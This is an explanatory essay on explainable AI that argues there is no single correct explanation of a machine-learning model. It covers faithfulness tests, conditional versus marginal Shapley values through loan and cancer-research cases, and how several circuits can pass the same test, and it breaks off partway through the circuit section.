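# Whether a Machine-Learning Model Has One Correct Explanation When Applications Justify Different Assumptions

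## What a correct explanation would be, and the argument that there is no single one

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer has tuned until the function's outputs fit many examples. Most modern models have so many parameters that nobody can tell by reading them why a given input leads to a given output. Researchers in explainable AI, also known as interpretability, therefore produce explanations, which are descriptions that are simpler than the model and meant to help people understand why it behaves as it does.

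Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates the probability of a disease from a patient's record, and for one patient the output is 0.9. Her clinician asks why, because he wants to know whether the figure rests on medically relevant evidence before he acts on it. The patient later turns out to be healthy, and the model's developer asks why, in order to find what in the record produced the misleading output and stop the model from relying on it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives both uses as cases in which an explanation has to match what the model does. If the explanation is wrong, the clinician trusts the output on the wrong grounds and the developer repairs the wrong thing. The clinician and the developer ask about the same output in the same words, but it is not obvious that one explanation correctly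 answers both.

### Explanations from outside and from inside

An input's features are the separate items in it, such as the age in a patient's record, a word in a sentence, or a pixel in an image. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in one output. A rationale only marks a set of features as important, often the few with the highest attributions. A researcher can often produce either one just by running the model on altered inputs and observing the output.

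Other explanations concern the inside of a neural network, a model that computes in layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as a chain in which the input is a(0), layer l turns a(l−1) into a(l), and the last layer's result is the output. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Researchers who study activations also use the word "features", but they mean roughly a direction or subspace among the activations, which may or may not correspond to a human concept.

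Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a layer's activations, to predict whether the model will refuse. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about refusal, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher must intervene on the activations. She sets them to a chosen value, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the refusal rate with the ordinary rate. An ablation is an intervention that switches off part of the network or replaces its activity. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much the output changes.

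### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process, from plausible ones, which convince people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation he believes gives the model's real grounds. The judge may be worst off if that explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

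An explanation's usefulness does not prove that it is faithful either. In their hypothetical system, the explanation highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

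Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in the literature. They did find three assumptions behind the tests that people were running:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently therefore fails.
- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if its explanation changes sharply under a small change of input that leaves the output alone.
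- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other. A tester can then erase the parts with the highest scores and expect the decision to change.

They did not endorse these assumptions, which they thought made it too easy to refute a method. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which could vary between models, tasks and regions of the input space. A later experiment supports the claim that it varies between kinds of input. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) reports a test on census data split at random into two populations, where each positive case had a 0.75 probability of being placed in the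 first population and each negative case a 0.25 probability. The test measured consistency, which is roughly how reliably inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Anchors, which explains predictions with short rules, had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP, a feature-attribution method, had the highest in the other (0.885).

Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree does not settle what an explanation has to be faithful to. Later in the same year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". Their example was a model in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor receives only those words. The highlight is faithful by the accepted standard, since nothing else reaches the predictor. But the selector may have already determined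 the decision and encoded it in the position or number of the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess such models' decisions on a sentiment data set from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. For two of the models it was right 59.7% and 62.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. This does not prove that the predictors used the pattern, but the definition of faithfulness does not rule this out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

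### The argument in four premises

The argument against a single correct explanation starts from these assumptions. Parts of it appear in many works since 2018, and one can put them together as follows:

1. An explanation simpler than the model rests on assumptions about what may be left out and how.
2. Different assumptions give explanations of the same model that differ in content.
3. The application, meaning the purpose for which someone wants the explanation, decides which assumptions are acceptable.
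4. No ranking of assumptions holds for all applications.

Therefore, nobody should expect a unique faithful explanation.

An explanation that left nothing out would be an exception to premise 1, and one candidate is the complete trace of the computation that led to an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this the "straightforward explanation" of the output. Every output of every network has one, and they grant that it is valid, causal and falsifiable, but it is not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, similarly conclude that an explanation a human can understand will be only approximately correct.

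Someone must then choose what to drop, and often what to replace it with. A researcher who wants to "remove" a patient's age still has to give the model some number. Zero, the average age and the age of a typical healthy patient each reflect a different assumption. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) treat an account as an explanation however complex it is. They use "interpretation" for the step from one explanation to a more understandable one, so in their terms premise 1 is about interpretation.

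For premise 2, Shanklin and colleagues offer a proof that, for any two of three published tests of faithfulness, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two tests rank in opposite orders. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question, given input x. *Sufficiency* is the loss of score when only the rationale is kept in the input, and a small loss counts as faithful. *Comprehensiveness* is the loss when only the rationale is removed, and a large loss counts as faithful. *Infidelity*, which applies to attributions, perturbs the input by random amounts I and averages (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², the squared gap between the change in score that the attribution φ predicts and the change that occurs.

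A made-up example shows how this can happen. A model reads the review "good, not bad" and gives the class "positive" a score of 0.95. Suppose its scores for parts of the review are these:

| Word | Score with only this word | Score without this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| not | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
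| bad | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The best one-word rationale is "good" by sufficiency but "bad" by comprehensiveness, because deleting "bad" makes "not" apply to "good". Both answers are true of the model, and they differ because the words interact. If the model added a fixed contribution for each word, deleting a word would lower the score by exactly that word's contribution, keeping only that word would lower it by the sum of the others, and the word with the largest contribution would rank first on both tests. The two tests would therefore agree under the linearity assumption, but a network that satisfied it would need little explanation.

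Premise 3 specifies who may choose. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) gives an early version, arguing that replacing a model with a pruned decision tree or a set of rules presupposes an application, or a group of users, that can tolerate the loss of accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues go further and derive this dependence on the application from the idea of accuracy itself. Only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of words alone is not a claim. One reader may take the list to mean that the output depends on these words, another that these words are enough to support it. How people use the list has to determine which claim is meant. A clinician who asks whether the medical evidence alone would support the diagnosis needs something like sufficiency, while a developer who suspects one entry in the record needs to know what happens without it.

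The purpose can also change what the explanation is about. Hancox-Li's *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (2020) distinguishes explanations of how a model turns inputs into outputs from explanations of how it captures real patterns in the world. An applicant refused a loan wants to know how the model used her data, whereas a cancer researcher may care about the model only for what it reveals about genes.

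Some writers also let the application decide how faithful an explanation must be. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a medical practitioner needs a faithful explanation for a diagnosis, but a student in an interactive lesson needs a plausible one. Premise 3 is about what makes an explanation faithful, and someone could accept either claim without the other.

Erasmus and colleagues resist this line of thought. They hold that something is an explanation because it maps accurately onto the world, whether or not anyone finds it simple or satisfying. A defender of premise 3 can accept accuracy as the standard but still insist, with Shanklin and colleagues, that it can't be applied until a purpose has fixed what the explanation claims. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a model's explanation has definite content before anyone wants to use it.

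The argument needs premise 4. Without it, applications might differ in how strict they are but agree on which assumptions are better, and the explanation under the best assumptions would then be the correct one, with the others as less demanding substitutes. For instance, one might require a rationale to do well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For "good, not bad", the whole review does well on both, but it leaves nothing out and so explains nothing. If the explanation has to be a single word, the user must give up something, and the clinician and the developer would give up different things. Hancox-Li says the search for a single set of requirements for all explanations of machine-learning models is likely to be "a fool's errand" because purposes, audiences and models differ so much.

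Premise 4 is also the one that people will reject if they believe a network has one natural division into parts. If such a division existed, an explanation in terms of those parts would have a claim to priority whatever the purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls this belief the "One True Decomposition" and finds it in much research on circuits and internal features. The paper contrasts it with biology and neuroscience, where mechanisms rarely have a single correct level of analysis.

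The conclusion is only that we should expect explanations to differ. Even if all four premises are true, the explanations could still coincide for a particular model, as they would for the additive one above.

### What "no single explanation" can mean

On the weak reading, each precise question about a model may have exactly one answer, and there are several explanations because there are several questions. For example, the word that best supports the output on its own is "good", but the word whose removal would change the output most is "bad". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes this view of explanatory goals. It holds that a neural network has no single correct explanation, because the right type of description depends on one's purposes. But once a researcher sets an explanatory task by choosing the questions to answer, the forms of explanation allowed and the measure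 of error, which explanation does best at that task is an objective matter.

On the strong reading, several answers remain even after all those choices. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the criteria used in the study of circuits guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour. Suppose the review in the example were "excellent, superb", and either word alone kept the score at 0.95. Someone who asks for one word that suffices would then have two fully correct answers to the same question. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. A question is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one answer, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contends that the most common tasks in the field are not identifiable, and researchers have found several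 competing circuits for one behaviour of one network.

The four premises support only the weak reading. They trace differences between explanations to differences between assumptions, and those to differences between applications, so they don't cover cases where the application and assumptions stay the same. The strong reading therefore needs separate evidence. Some cases fall between the two readings because naming an application seldom settles every assumption. For example, many precise questions fit the purpose "to contest a decision". Two explanations that differ because of an assumption left unsettled in this way answer different questions, even if both are meant for the same user.

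Both readings concern one trained model. A third kind of plurality, easily confused with them, involves different models that fit the same data about equally well but work differently inside. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. Hancox-Li reports a study by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin of almost equally accurate models of reoffending, fitted to the data behind COMPAS, a risk score for defendants. Models that gave more importance to race gave less to criminal history. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states more generally that two models of indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input. Such cases are a problem for the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, at least where the models also agree in their predictions, but they are not evidence that any one of the models has more than one correct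 explanation. A faithful explanation of the model that scored a defendant could still tell him nothing about what another model, trained on the same data, would have counted against him.

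## Feature attribution: the loan applicant and the cancer researcher

The best-known case for premise 3 comes from feature attribution. One of its most popular methods, the Shapley value, needs an assumption about what a model would output if part of the input were unknown. For some years, researchers disagreed about which assumption was correct. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that this depends on the application, so a refused loan applicant and a cancer researcher should make different assumptions. They ran experiments to support this.

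### What the Shapley formula leaves open

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to share out the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which set S of employees comes to work. Game theorists call the function v a game and the employees its players. Suppose all M employees arrive one at a time. Each arrival changes the profit by an amount that may depend on who is already there. An employee's Shapley value is the change that her arrival makes, averaged over all M! possible orders:

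φ_i = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here R is an order of arrival, and S_R is the set of employees who come before employee i in that order.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. The shares must add up to the profit with everyone present minus the profit with nobody present (efficiency). Two players who would add the same amount to every group must get the same share (symmetry). A player who adds nothing to any group must get nothing (dummy player). If a game is the sum of two smaller games, each player's share must be the sum of her shares in those games (additivity).

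To explain a model's output, researchers treat the features as the players and the output as the profit. Unlike a company, which can open with half its staff, a model that expects ten numbers usually cannot run on five, so researchers have to decide what v(S) is when only the features in S are known. Shapley's theorem gives exactly one attribution for each v but does not determine v, so it can't show that a model's output has only one correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

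Two choices dominate the literature. Let x be the input whose output needs explaining, and let X be a random input from the data.

- The *observational* choice is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over inputs that share x's values for the known features.
- The *interventional* choice is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It keeps x's values for the known features and fills in the rest from random inputs, whether or not the resulting combination is likely. This breaks the dependence between the known features and the others.

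Many authors call the resulting attributions "conditional" and "marginal" Shapley values. The two agree if the features are statistically independent of each other.

A small example shows how they differ. A model takes two features and returns the first, so f(x) = x1. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output is 0, so the difference to divide between the features is 1.

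| Known features | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.8 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Among inputs with x2 = 1, x1 and the output both average 0.8. The interventional calculation ignores the correlation between x1 and x2 and fills in x1 from the whole population, where its average is 0.

The two features can be added in either order. If x1 comes first, it adds 1 and x2 then adds nothing, under either choice. If x2 comes first, the observational choice gives it 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for x1, while the interventional choice gives it nothing and gives x1 the full 1. The observational values are therefore (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 for x1 and (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 for x2, and the interventional values are 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1 and satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms, but the observational attribution gives 40%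 of the credit to x2, which the model does not use.

### The complaint against each choice

Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a further axiom, Dummy, which requires φ_i to be 0 if changing feature i never changes the model's output, whatever the values of the other features. In the example, x2 meets this condition, so an attribution of 0.4 violates the axiom.

Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom is about the model, but its name is easily confused with Shapley's axiom about dummy players, which is about the game. Chen and colleagues warn against this confusion in their 2022 paper. In the observational game x2 is not a dummy player, because knowing it raises v from 0 to 0.8. So Dummy doesn't follow from the axioms that made Shapley values attractive, and anyone who adopts it has to argue separately that an explanation should credit only features the model uses.

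Critics object that computing interventional values requires querying the model on inputs that cannot occur. *RelShap* (2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". In the two-feature example, the interventional calculation pairs x2 = 1 with values of x1 such as −2. That value is only two standard deviations below average in the whole population, but more than four and a half below among inputs with x2 = 1, where x1 has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A model that copies x1 still behaves normally on such inputs, but for a complicated model they may lie far from the training data, and its output may be arbitrary.

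This also makes interventional values easy to manipulate. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes a case in which all the data lie along a diagonal of the input space. Changing the function away from the diagonal can change its interventional Shapley values without affecting any predictions on the data. The simplest such case is the two-feature example with a correlation of 1, so that x1 and x2 are always equal. The models f(x) = x1 and g(x) = x2 then give the same output for every input that occurs. The interventional values at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g, while the observational values are (0.5, 0.5) for both. Anyone who wants to know which input the model uses needs the interventional values, but someone who cares only how the model treats the people it scores might say that f and g do not differ.

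Shapley values can be misleading whichever of the two is chosen. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found misleading values even for uniformly distributed inputs, where both choices give the same values.

### The experiments of 2020

Most researchers had favored one version or the other, though according to Chen and colleagues, one group saw the existence of two incompatible versions as an irreconcilable problem for the method. In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues defended both versions, for different purposes. An attribution can be "true to the model", which calls for interventional values, or "true to the data", which calls for observational ones.

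They worked with linear models, for which both kinds of value are manageable. If f(x) = b + Σ β_i x_i, the interventional value of feature i is

φ_i = β_i(x_i − μ_i)

where μ_i is the feature's average. The observational values also require the average of each unknown feature given every possible set of known ones. To obtain these, Chen and colleagues assumed that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. They began with simulated data, the model f(x) = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 and the input (1, 1, 1). For independent features both methods give (1, 2, 3). Correlation then spreads the observational credit. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of ρ and x1 is independent of both, the observational values work out as (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2), so with a correlation near 1 the two features get almost the same credit despite their different coefficients. Higher correlations also meant that the estimates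 took longer to settle.

The next experiment used health-survey records of 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed attributions for these features and for body mass index (BMI), which the model did not use. BMI's interventional value was zero, but its observational value was not, because BMI is correlated with features that the model uses. Including BMI also lowered the importance of the other features. Observational values therefore also depend on which features researchers choose to include in the explanation, even if the model does not use them.

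#### The loan applicant

For the loan case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. This model is linear in the log odds of default. They argued that refused applicants want to know what they would have to change to get a loan, so they ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted log odds had fallen after each step. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

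This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test measures very nearly the quantity that interventional values are defined to rank. In a linear model, setting feature i to its average lowers the log odds by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the interventional value of feature i. If features are set to their averages in order of interventional value, highest first, no other order can produce a larger fall in the log odds after any number of steps, so observational values could at best have tied. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result makes sense given how the two values are defined. The data only show how large the gap is for these loans.

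The test also assumes that an applicant can set any feature to its average and leave the rest alone. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examines which features people could change. For a logistic regression on a home-equity credit data set, it reports that 41.0% of refused applicants could have reversed the decision by altering a single feature. Only 22.7% of the explanations from SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, contained at least one such feature. A version of SHAP that accounted for which changes were possible raised the figure to 29.7%.

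#### The cancer researcher

The other case comes from cancer biology. Researchers measure the activity of many genes in patients' samples, train a model to predict how the samples respond to a drug, and use the model to decide which genes to investigate. Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia but simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes determined it. They picked 40 genes at random out of 1,000 and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values.

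The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops the gene that matters, that gene's interventional value is zero, and the biologist will never test it. Observational values give that gene some credit because it is correlated with the gene the model kept. The Dummy axiom is harmful for this purpose, since the biologist does not care which of several correlated genes one model kept.

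Unlike the loan test, this one did not have its outcome built in. Spreading credit could have made the ranking worse, because it also raises genes that have no effect and are merely correlated with one that does. But the simulated response was a plain sum of gene measurements, and the evidence does not extend far beyond that case. Observational values also do not measure causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares them with interventional values and with do-SHAP, a third version that uses knowledge of what causes what. In a simulated salary example, observational and interventional values both gave a misleading picture of the process that produced the salaries. A biologist could do better with do-SHAP if she knew the causal structure, but that structure is much of what she is trying to discover.

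Chen and colleagues also tried an Elastic Net, whose milder penalty lets correlated genes share the weight. Interventional values for the Elastic Net recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values for the Lasso, and about as many as observational values for the Lasso. Estimating the terms for the observational values had taken six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. The biologist needs credit to be spread among correlated genes, but she can do this in the model just as well as in the explanation, so her purpose does not commit her to observational values.

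### What work since 2025 has added

Several recent papers restate the 2020 conclusion more sharply. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats interventional values as answers to a question about the prediction function, and observational values as answers to a question about which features carry information under the data-generating process. For the second question, it considers querying the model on unlikely inputs a real drawback. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) object that interventional values give too much weight to a model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data. They adopt observational values, but make an exception for readers interested only in the algebra.

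There is less agreement about which version is standard in practice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional version as dominant and notes that the most common open-source packages compute it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the observational version as standard. Some of the confusion dates from SHAP's origin. Chen and colleagues (2020) explain that its inventors defined it with the observational version, then used the interventional one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. A user who receives "SHAP values" without further details may not know which version they have.

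In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) used both interventional and observational values to explain a model's predicted price for one house. The house's floor area of 1,360 square feet lowered the predicted price by about $97,000 according to the interventional values and by about $316,000 according to the observational ones. Both figures compare the house with an average over other houses, and Xu and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell from either figure what floor area it is being compared with.

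*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared whole feature rankings from interventional sampling with those from an approximation to observational sampling, which draws replacement values from similar records. For data on incomes, bicycle rentals, Californian housing and diabetes, the reported agreement (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 no relation) ranged from about 0.47 to 0.70. If there are no ties, this means the two methods put 73% to 85% of feature pairs in the same order. The largest changes affected strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude.

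Part of any such disagreement may be noise, since most Shapley values are estimated from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) held the model and the choice of value function fixed and repeated the estimation five times for 79 people in a diabetes data set. The top feature differed between two runs in 5% to 6% of comparisons for observational values and in 7% to 9% for interventional ones. More computation can reduce this kind of disagreement, but it can't reconcile the two figures for the house, because they estimate different quantities.

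One attempted compromise, *RelShap*, starts from either choice and rules out combinations that break known rules about the data, such as the 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". By default it uses interventional sampling, so it avoids some impossible inputs without estimating how all the features are related. The user still has to decide whether combinations that are possible but very rare should count.

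It is less clear that the choice of Shapley value helps people make better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) gave 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight definitions of the Shapley value and collected 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably improved accuracy over having no explanation. Observational values raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by about 58%, while interventional values had no clear effect on confidence. This counts against choosing a version because users find it convincing. But all the participants had the same task, judging whether a case was risky, so the study does not test whether other purposes, such as changing a decision or finding out what the model relied on, call for different values.

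### Two users of one model

One objection to how Chen and colleagues set up their two cases is that, by Hancox-Li's distinction, the bank's customer is asking about a model and the biologist is asking about the world. Someone who thinks every model has one correct explanation can therefore accept both experimental results and say that interventional values explain the model, while observational values, where useful, explain something else. The Elastic Net result supports this objection because it shows that the biologist can discard the model she started with. If the objection is right, the two cases don't support premise 3.

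A better test would involve two people asking about the same model, neither of whom can change it. Suppose a bank's model computes a risk score from the length of an applicant's credit history, and the bank has deliberately left out age. Let x1 measure how short the applicant's history is and x2 how young she is, with the same correlation of 0.8 as before, and let the score be f(x) = x1. The bank refuses a loan to an applicant with the input (1, 1), who has a shorter history and is younger than average.

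The applicant wants a different decision. For her, the interventional values (1, 0) are right in one important respect, because her score would be the same if she were older but had the same credit history. An explanation that attributed 40% of the score to her age would mislead her about the obstacles she faces. United States law supports the same conclusion. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, a creditor who refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and these must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. Her age can hardly be one of those reasons if the model never uses it.

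An auditor, by contrast, suspects that the model puts young people at a disadvantage through features that stand in for age. The interventional value of 0 doesn't help her, because it only reflects the bank's decision to leave age out, which she already knew about. The observational calculation does pick up what she is looking for. Among applicants with x2 = 1, the average score is 0.8 higher than in the whole population, and age gets a share of 0.4. If she had to respect the Dummy axiom, she could not express her suspicion as an attribution. Chen and colleagues mention this use in both papers, and in the 2022 paper they recommend observational values for detecting reliance on a protected attribute through correlated features, and interventional values for debugging a model.

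The auditor's result depends on how age and credit history are related among the bank's customers, so the objector might answer that she is also asking about the world. But interventional values depend on the customers too. The formula β_i(x_i − μ_i) contains the average μ_i, so if the bank opened a branch in a university town, an applicant's values would change even though the model and her record had not. Interventional values do require less information about the population, since they need the distribution of the unknown features but not how it varies with the known ones. This is a difference of degree, and it does not show that only one of the two people is asking about the model. One can still hold that each of them has asked a separate question with a single correct answer, but one must then accept that the purpose decides which question to ask.

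So the example supports premise 3, although neither user's purpose determines a complete explanation. The applicant still needs to know whom the bank is comparing her with. Suppose another model adds up two risk features, debt and missed payments, and she scores 2 on debt and 1.5 on missed payments. Compared with the average applicant, who scores 0 on both, her main problem is debt. But if accepted applicants average −0.1 on debt and −0.8 on missed payments, her values compared with them are 2.1 and 2.3, and her main problem is missed payments. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposed Shapley values with a fixed reference for this kind of notice, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses applicants who passed as the reference. The values then add up exactly to the gap in score, but, as the 2026 paper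 acknowledges, this doesn't show that the reference is appropriate. A careless reference can make the result meaningless. In a linear example from the 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues, with zero as the reference for every feature, being male had a value of 0 when the data coded men as 0 and −10 when it coded men as 1, although the two models were equivalent.

The applicant may not need an attribution. Interventional values describe what happens when someone changes one of the model's inputs, but she can only change things in the world, where one change often leads to others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and told that she would get it with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, a similar input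 that would have led to a different decision, and it answers her question more directly than an attribution does. But if she needs two years to save the money, she will be 34 when she applies again, and whether the advice still holds depends on the model. Günther and colleagues want the provider to state how far the other features can change before the advice fails.

The auditor must look at many applicants, not just one. In the credit-history example, the observational value of age is always 0.4 times x2, so it is 0 for an applicant of average age, even though the model disadvantages young people as much as before. A positive value also doesn't reveal the bank's motive, since it would be the same whether the bank chose credit history as a disguise for age or because it predicts repayment. The auditor may not need Shapley values at all, since Chen and colleagues noted in 2020 that a simple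 analysis of correlations can also identify stand-ins. In this example, the average difference of 0.8 is easier to interpret than the share of 0.4. Her case shows that a good explanation of a model may sometimes credit a feature that the model does not read, but not that observational Shapley values are the best way to do this.

The choice between the assumptions depends on access to the model as well as on purpose. An auditor from outside the bank may have only the applicants' records and their scores. She then cannot run the model on new combinations of features, so she cannot compute interventional values in the usual way. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for this situation and describes its explanations as true to the data "by necessity". A consumer group that wanted to advise refused applicants but had only the same records would have to use observational values, even though they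 are the wrong ones for its purpose.

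## Several circuits can pass the same test on one network

The applicant and the auditor need different explanations because they ask different questions. The strong reading concerns a harder case, where two researchers study the same behaviour of the same network, allow the same kinds of explanation, and apply the same test, but still reach different explanations. Shapley values can't provide such a case, because Shapley's theorem allows exactly one attribution for each choice of v. Circuits have no comparable guarantee of uniqueness, and more than one may pass the usual test of ablating everything outside the circuit.

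### Identifiable questions and equivalence classes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines "equivalence class" and "identifiable" relative to an explanatory task that a researcher has set. Each candidate explanation has an average error over the questions in that task. The candidates with the lowest error form the equivalence class, and the task is identifiable if this class has only one member, ignoring differences agreed not to matter.

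When a task is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help a researcher choose among the members of an equivalence class, because they all have exactly the same error. This differs from noise, such as the variation between repeated SHAP runs, which larger samples reduce.

The paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output always equals X, and either node alone is enough to produce it. The four possible circuits are neither node, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The usual test sets every node outside the circuit to 0 and compares the output with that of the whole network. In the table, the second column shows the result of this test, and the last two show the result when the researcher also sets A or B to 1. Setting a node outside the circuit has no effect, because the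 test already holds it at 0.

| Parts kept | Output | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole network | X | 1 | 1 |
| neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | X | 1 | X |
| {B} | X | X | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits pass the usual test without error. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that passes, but here {A} and {B} tie for smallest. Swapping A and B does not change the network, so any preference based on what the nodes do rather than their names must rank the two circuits equally.

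The last two columns rule out both {A} and {B}. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 but {B} outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} matches the network in every case, so the preference for small circuits would have discarded the only circuit that passes the stricter test. Intervening on A alone would also have ruled out both smaller circuits if the researcher had tried both values. With A set to 0 and X equal to 1, the network still outputs 1 through B, but {A} outputs 0.

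Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass every test exactly, because an explanation that passes all the tests also passes any subset of them. Dropping tests therefore can't make an explanation unique. This reasoning doesn't apply when every candidate makes some errors, because a new test can then change which one has the lowest average error. In a large network, researchers also don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

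The explanation {A} is correct if it means that A is enough to produce the output, which is also true of B. It is false if it means that the network produces its output through A alone. The usual test supports only the first reading, but researchers who speak of "the circuit" for a behaviour suggest the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that the size of one component's effect on the output is identifiable, but the claim that the mechanism is located in that component is not.

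### Thousands of explanations for a network with six hidden neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in networks that had learned their task. They trained small networks to compute logic gates such as exclusive or (XOR), whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which simpler gates the network combines to compute its output and where each of them is in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies researchers use on larger models.

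One strategy finds the circuit first and then the algorithm. For an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then searched each circuit for interpretations, which assign a logic gate to every neuron. A valid interpretation had to split each neuron's activations into a 0 range and a 1 range that agreed with its gate on the data. The circuits averaged about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

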